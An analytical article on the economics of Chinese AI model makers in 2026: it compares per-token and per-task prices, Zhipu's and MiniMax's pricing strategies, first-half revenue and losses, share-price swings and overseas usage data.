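Zhipu and MiniMax each had more revenue in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, but both lost more than twice as much as they took in. Models at a given level of ability became much cheaper during the year, though some new flagships cost more than the models they replaced.

### What the models cost

The table gives prices per million output tokens, which are the tokens a model generates. The price for M4 is the overseas price given in 每日经济新闻's *股价大涨超40%！MiniMax，重磅发布* (2026) ("MiniMax shares up over 40 percent after major release").

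| Model | Date of price | Output price |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | January 2025 | $60.00 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | $2.19 |
| Doubao 2.0 Mini | February 2026 | $0.31 |
| MiniMax M2.5, slower version | February 2026 | $1.20 |
| Doubao 2.0 Pro | February 2026 | $2.37 |
| MiniMax M2.5, faster version | February 2026 | $2.40 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, off-peak | September 2026 | $0.60 |
| MiniMax M4 | December 2026 | $3.10 |

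Doubao 2.0 Pro and the faster M2.5 cost slightly more than R1 had a year earlier, but they were more capable. R1 had already brought prices down to about this level. Chinese models were still much cheaper than foreign ones. Xiong Wei, an analyst at UBS Securities, estimated in September that Chinese API prices can average around 10 to 20 percent of international competitors' prices, according to *Better Models Aren't Enough* (Lucia, 2026).

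A price list doesn't show what a finished task costs, because models use different numbers of tokens and fail at different rates:

cost per finished task = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) ÷ success rate

The results ARC Prize posted in March for puzzles with unfamiliar rules show how much the success rate matters. The last column divides each model's cost per puzzle by its score.

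| Model | Cost per puzzle attempted | Score | Cost per puzzle solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $0.28 | 12% | $2.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | $0.12 | 4% | $3.00 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | $0.17 | 5% | $3.40 |
| GLM-5 | $0.27 | 5% | $5.40 |

Kimi K2.5 cost more than twice as much per attempt as DeepSeek-V3.2 but less per solved puzzle. The other three models solved so few puzzles that their order could easily change.

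The formula also assumes that noticing a failure costs nothing, which is rarely true at work. In August, Artificial Analysis put the average cost of a task at $0.06 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and $2.34 for Claude Opus 5, ITHome reported. The difference of $2.28 pays for little more than two minutes of a programmer's time at $60 an hour. Opus is probably the cheaper choice if it saves the programmer one round of corrections, but almost certainly not for sorting a million customer comments.

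### Why Zhipu raised its price while MiniMax advertised a low one

On February 11, the day before GLM-5 came out, Zhipu announced a 30 percent price increase for its coding subscription, citing strong demand. A day later, MiniMax advertised M2.5 as "intelligence too cheap to meter", at $1 an hour. ChinaTalk noted that Zhipu's increase went against what had looked like a price war among Chinese coding agents.

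The two companies were pricing different things. MiniMax's slogan referred to its per-token price, under which customers pay in proportion to their use. Subscribers pay a flat fee, so the company bears the cost of heavy use.

MiniMax's annual Max subscription for the high-speed version of M2 cost $800, or $67 a month. In MiniMax's test, M2.5 used about 3.5 million tokens per coding task, which would cost roughly $1.35 at the faster version's full price, or $0.53 if the service cached most of the input. A subscriber would therefore use up the monthly fee after about 50 such tasks, or 125 with good caching, unless the plan's limits stopped them first.

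Scarce computing power makes this problem worse. If a company can't get more chips, it has to turn users away, slow the service for everyone or charge more. Zhipu was also about to offer a model that needed more computing power, with four times as many active parameters as MiniMax's M2.5. MiniMax could compete on price partly because M2.5 was so small.

Both companies had also just listed on the stock exchange, and they had different things to show investors. Zhipu's API business had a gross margin of −0.4 percent in the first half of 2025, so the service cost slightly more to provide than customers paid. If costs stayed the same, a 30 percent price rise would bring the margin to about 23 percent. MiniMax earned most of its revenue abroad, where a low price was a simple way to get developers to try an unfamiliar brand. Neither company has given these reasons for its pricing, but they fit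 the figures.

The contrast was weaker for subscriptions. Even after the increase, Zhipu's Max plan cost $960 for the first year, according to ChinaTalk, compared with $1,500 for MiniMax's Ultra plan and $1,908 for Kimi's highest tier. The plans may allow different amounts of use, so the cheapest isn't necessarily the best value.

### Revenue and losses

The table compares Zhipu's and MiniMax's results for the first half of 2026. Zhipu's figures, converted at 6.73 yuan to the dollar, come from 虎嗅网's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026) ("Revenue up fourfold, 2 billion lost, and Zhipu has yet to prove itself"). MiniMax's come from 卜's *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%* (2026) ("MiniMax's first-half revenue up 283 percent").

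| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $142 million | $117 million |
| Growth from a year earlier | 400% | 283% |
| Share from API and related business services | 86.5% | 63.4% |
| Gross margin | 26.4% | 17.9% |
| Research and development | $317 million | $297 million |
| Net loss | $308 million | $358 million |
| Adjusted loss | $292 million | $293 million |

Excluding items such as share-based pay and changes in the book value of financial instruments, Zhipu's loss grew by 12 percent from a year earlier and MiniMax's more than doubled. Both companies reported smaller net losses because net loss includes those items.

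Zhipu's business changed the most. A year earlier, 85 percent of its revenue had come from installing models on customers' own computers. That business shrank by a fifth, while API revenue grew more than 27-fold and exceeded the company's total revenue for 2025. Although the API margin rose to 24.6 percent, Zhipu's overall margin fell from 50 percent because API access is less profitable than installation had been.

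Zhipu's cost of running its models fell by 80 percent per token after the start of the year, according to 凤凰网's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元，同比增长399.7%* (2026) ("Zhipu's first-half revenue up 399.7 percent"), so the price rise can't have been the main reason for the better API margin. Token use rose more than 40-fold over the same period, which made the total computing bill about eight times as large despite the lower cost per token. This helps explain why growth alone hasn't made Zhipu profitable.

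The companies also reported much larger annualized revenue figures. Zhipu multiplied its August revenue by 12 to get $1.6 billion, up from $1 billion in early July. That implies August revenue of about $133 million, nearly as much as in the first half of the year. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, put his company's annualized August figure at more than $800 million (刘, 2026, *上半年收入超去年全年，MiniMax创始人：下一阶段拼速度和决策*, "First-half revenue tops all of last year"). Annualized revenue is a projection, and it can fall quickly when rivals cut their prices.

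### The rise and fall of the two stocks

Zhipu's shares rose about 70 percent in the week of GLM-5's release. Huang and Yang linked the jump to the model's early rollout and to JPMorgan's new coverage of the stock, so the rise can't be attributed to GLM-5 alone. Both companies' shares climbed much further before collapsing.

| Share price (Hong Kong dollars) | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price, January | 116.20 | 165.00 |
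| Peak | 2,980 (June 22) | 1,330 (March) |
| Close on October 22 | 460.80 | 160.70 |
| Late November | 329.40 (November 24, during trading) | 87.40 (November 25, close) |

The October prices come from 东方财富网's *MiniMax破发！大模型价格战白热化 双雄回撤均超八成* (2026) ("MiniMax falls below offer price as model price war intensifies"). Zhipu's November price comes from 每日经济新闻's *港股大模型股高开低走 智谱震幅近20%* (2026) ("AI model shares open high and slide"), and MiniMax's comes from Securities Times' *MiniMax股价冲高回落，新一代大模型M4完成国产芯片推理部署* (2026) ("MiniMax shares jump, then fall back").

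By late November, MiniMax had lost 93 percent of its peak value and Zhipu 89 percent. Zhipu still traded at almost three times its offer price, but investors who bought MiniMax at the offer price had lost nearly half their money.

Competition was one reason MiniMax's share price fell. 凤凰网's *MiniMax股价跌破IPO发行价，回吐自1月上市以来全部涨幅* (2026) ("MiniMax falls below its IPO price") pointed to cheap new models from Chinese rivals and steep price cuts by OpenAI and Anthropic. The shares had already dropped sharply in June, when MiniMax halved the price of M3.

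The supply of shares grew too. In July, early shareholders' agreement not to sell expired, and MiniMax raised another HK$16 billion ($2 billion) for computing and model development, according to Hsiao (2026) in *MiniMax bets US$2 billion on AI infrastructure*.

MiniMax's shares rose as much as 48 percent on December 4, the day after the company released M4, according to 财新网's *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%* (2026) ("MiniMax finally releases 2.74-trillion-parameter model"). Much of the gain had disappeared by the afternoon. Zhipu's shares rose 19 percent the same morning and then briefly fell below their previous close, so these prices are a poor measure of model quality.

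### Developers outside China

The best-known figures on use come from the routing service OpenRouter. By July 12, Chinese models had received more weekly requests there than US models for 11 weeks in a row, according to China Daily's *Chinese AI models gain global users* (2026). The run began at the end of April, just after DeepSeek released V4, so V4 probably contributed more to it than the February models did.

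From February 8, Chinese models accounted for more than 30 percent of the tokens that US companies used on OpenRouter each week, with a peak of 46 percent. Kimi K2.5 was already available on that date and GLM-5 was free under the name Pony Alpha, but M2.5 and Qwen3.5 weren't out yet.

If Chinese models cost 10 to 20 percent as much per token as their rivals, as Xiong estimated, then even 46 percent of tokens would account for only about 8 to 15 percent of spending. Token share also doesn't show how many people use the models, since one busy agent can use more tokens than thousands of chatbot users. And OpenRouter doesn't count customers who go directly to OpenAI or Anthropic, or companies that run open models on their own servers.

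M2.5 was downloaded 605,000 times in one month, but that figure doesn't show how many people used the model. Automated systems may download the same files repeatedly.

The weekly figures also vary widely. On November 30, a headline in 每日经济新闻 put Chinese models' weekly use at 11.9 times the US figure, after a rise of nearly 50 percent in a week. It attributed 100 trillion tokens to a single DeepSeek model. Real demand seldom grows that fast, but a free offer or a few very large customers could cause such a jump.

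MiniMax's financial results are better evidence that people abroad pay for Chinese AI. Its revenue from outside mainland China more than tripled to $70.8 million in the first half of the year, although that figure includes sales of consumer products such as its video generator.

Price may not be the main attraction for large companies. ITHome reported that in an IDC survey of European businesses, the top two reasons for using Chinese models on a large scale were security and compliance requirements, and better performance. Open models can help with security because a company can run them on its own servers without sending its data to anyone. But managers may prefer to tell a surveyor they chose a model for quality rather than price.

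### Chatbot users in China

In February, Doubao had about two and a half times as many daily users as Qwen and more than five times as many as Yuanbao. Vouchers and prizes from the holiday giveaways inflated all three apps' user counts, so the counts are weak evidence of how the apps compared at the end of the year.

Kenneth Fong, who heads China internet research at UBS, said in September that user traffic and time spent on phones were no longer growing much, Lucia reported. Time spent on a chatbot therefore has to come from other apps, some of which belong to the same company. If people ask Doubao a question instead of opening Douyin, ByteDance may gain an AI user but lose a chance to show an ad.

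### Whether prices rose or fell

Business customers also became more careful about spending on AI. Xiong described a change from "token-maxxing", or encouraging employees to use as much AI as possible, to "token optimization". As their bills grew, companies found it hard to tell what they were getting for the money. Xiong thinks this helps Chinese open models, which are good enough for repetitive or low-risk work.

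Zhipu's chairman, Liu Debing, predicted at the company's August results briefing that the price of any given level of intelligence would keep falling, while models that could do new kinds of work would still sell for higher prices, according to Yicai's *期内亏损收窄，智谱强调收入构成转变并回应算力储备与行业竞争* (2026) ("Loss narrows as Zhipu stresses its new revenue mix"). Liu has an interest in saying so, since Zhipu had raised its own price, but the year's price lists are mostly consistent with his prediction.

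DeepSeek is the clearest example of the first trend. V4-Pro apparently cost $1.74 per million tokens of new input in April. In September DeepSeek charged $0.15 off-peak for V4.1-Flash, which it described as the better model. The price had fallen about 91 percent in less than five months, though DeepSeek had also begun charging double at busy times.

MiniMax shows both trends. It halved M3's price in June, and Yan said in August that the next version, M3.1, should cost a third as much to run as M3 had at launch, with price cuts to follow. M4 then came out at $0.80 for input and $3.10 for output, compared with $0.30 and $2.40 for the faster M2.5. A coding task that used as many tokens as M2.5 did would cost about $3.14 at M4's full prices, up from $1.35. That is a much smaller increase than the one in parameters used for each token, which is almost sevenfold.

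Zhipu charged the same API price for GLM-5.4 as for its previous model. Overall, prices fell for customers who found the February models capable enough, but those who always wanted the newest flagship often saved nothing, and MiniMax's customers paid more.
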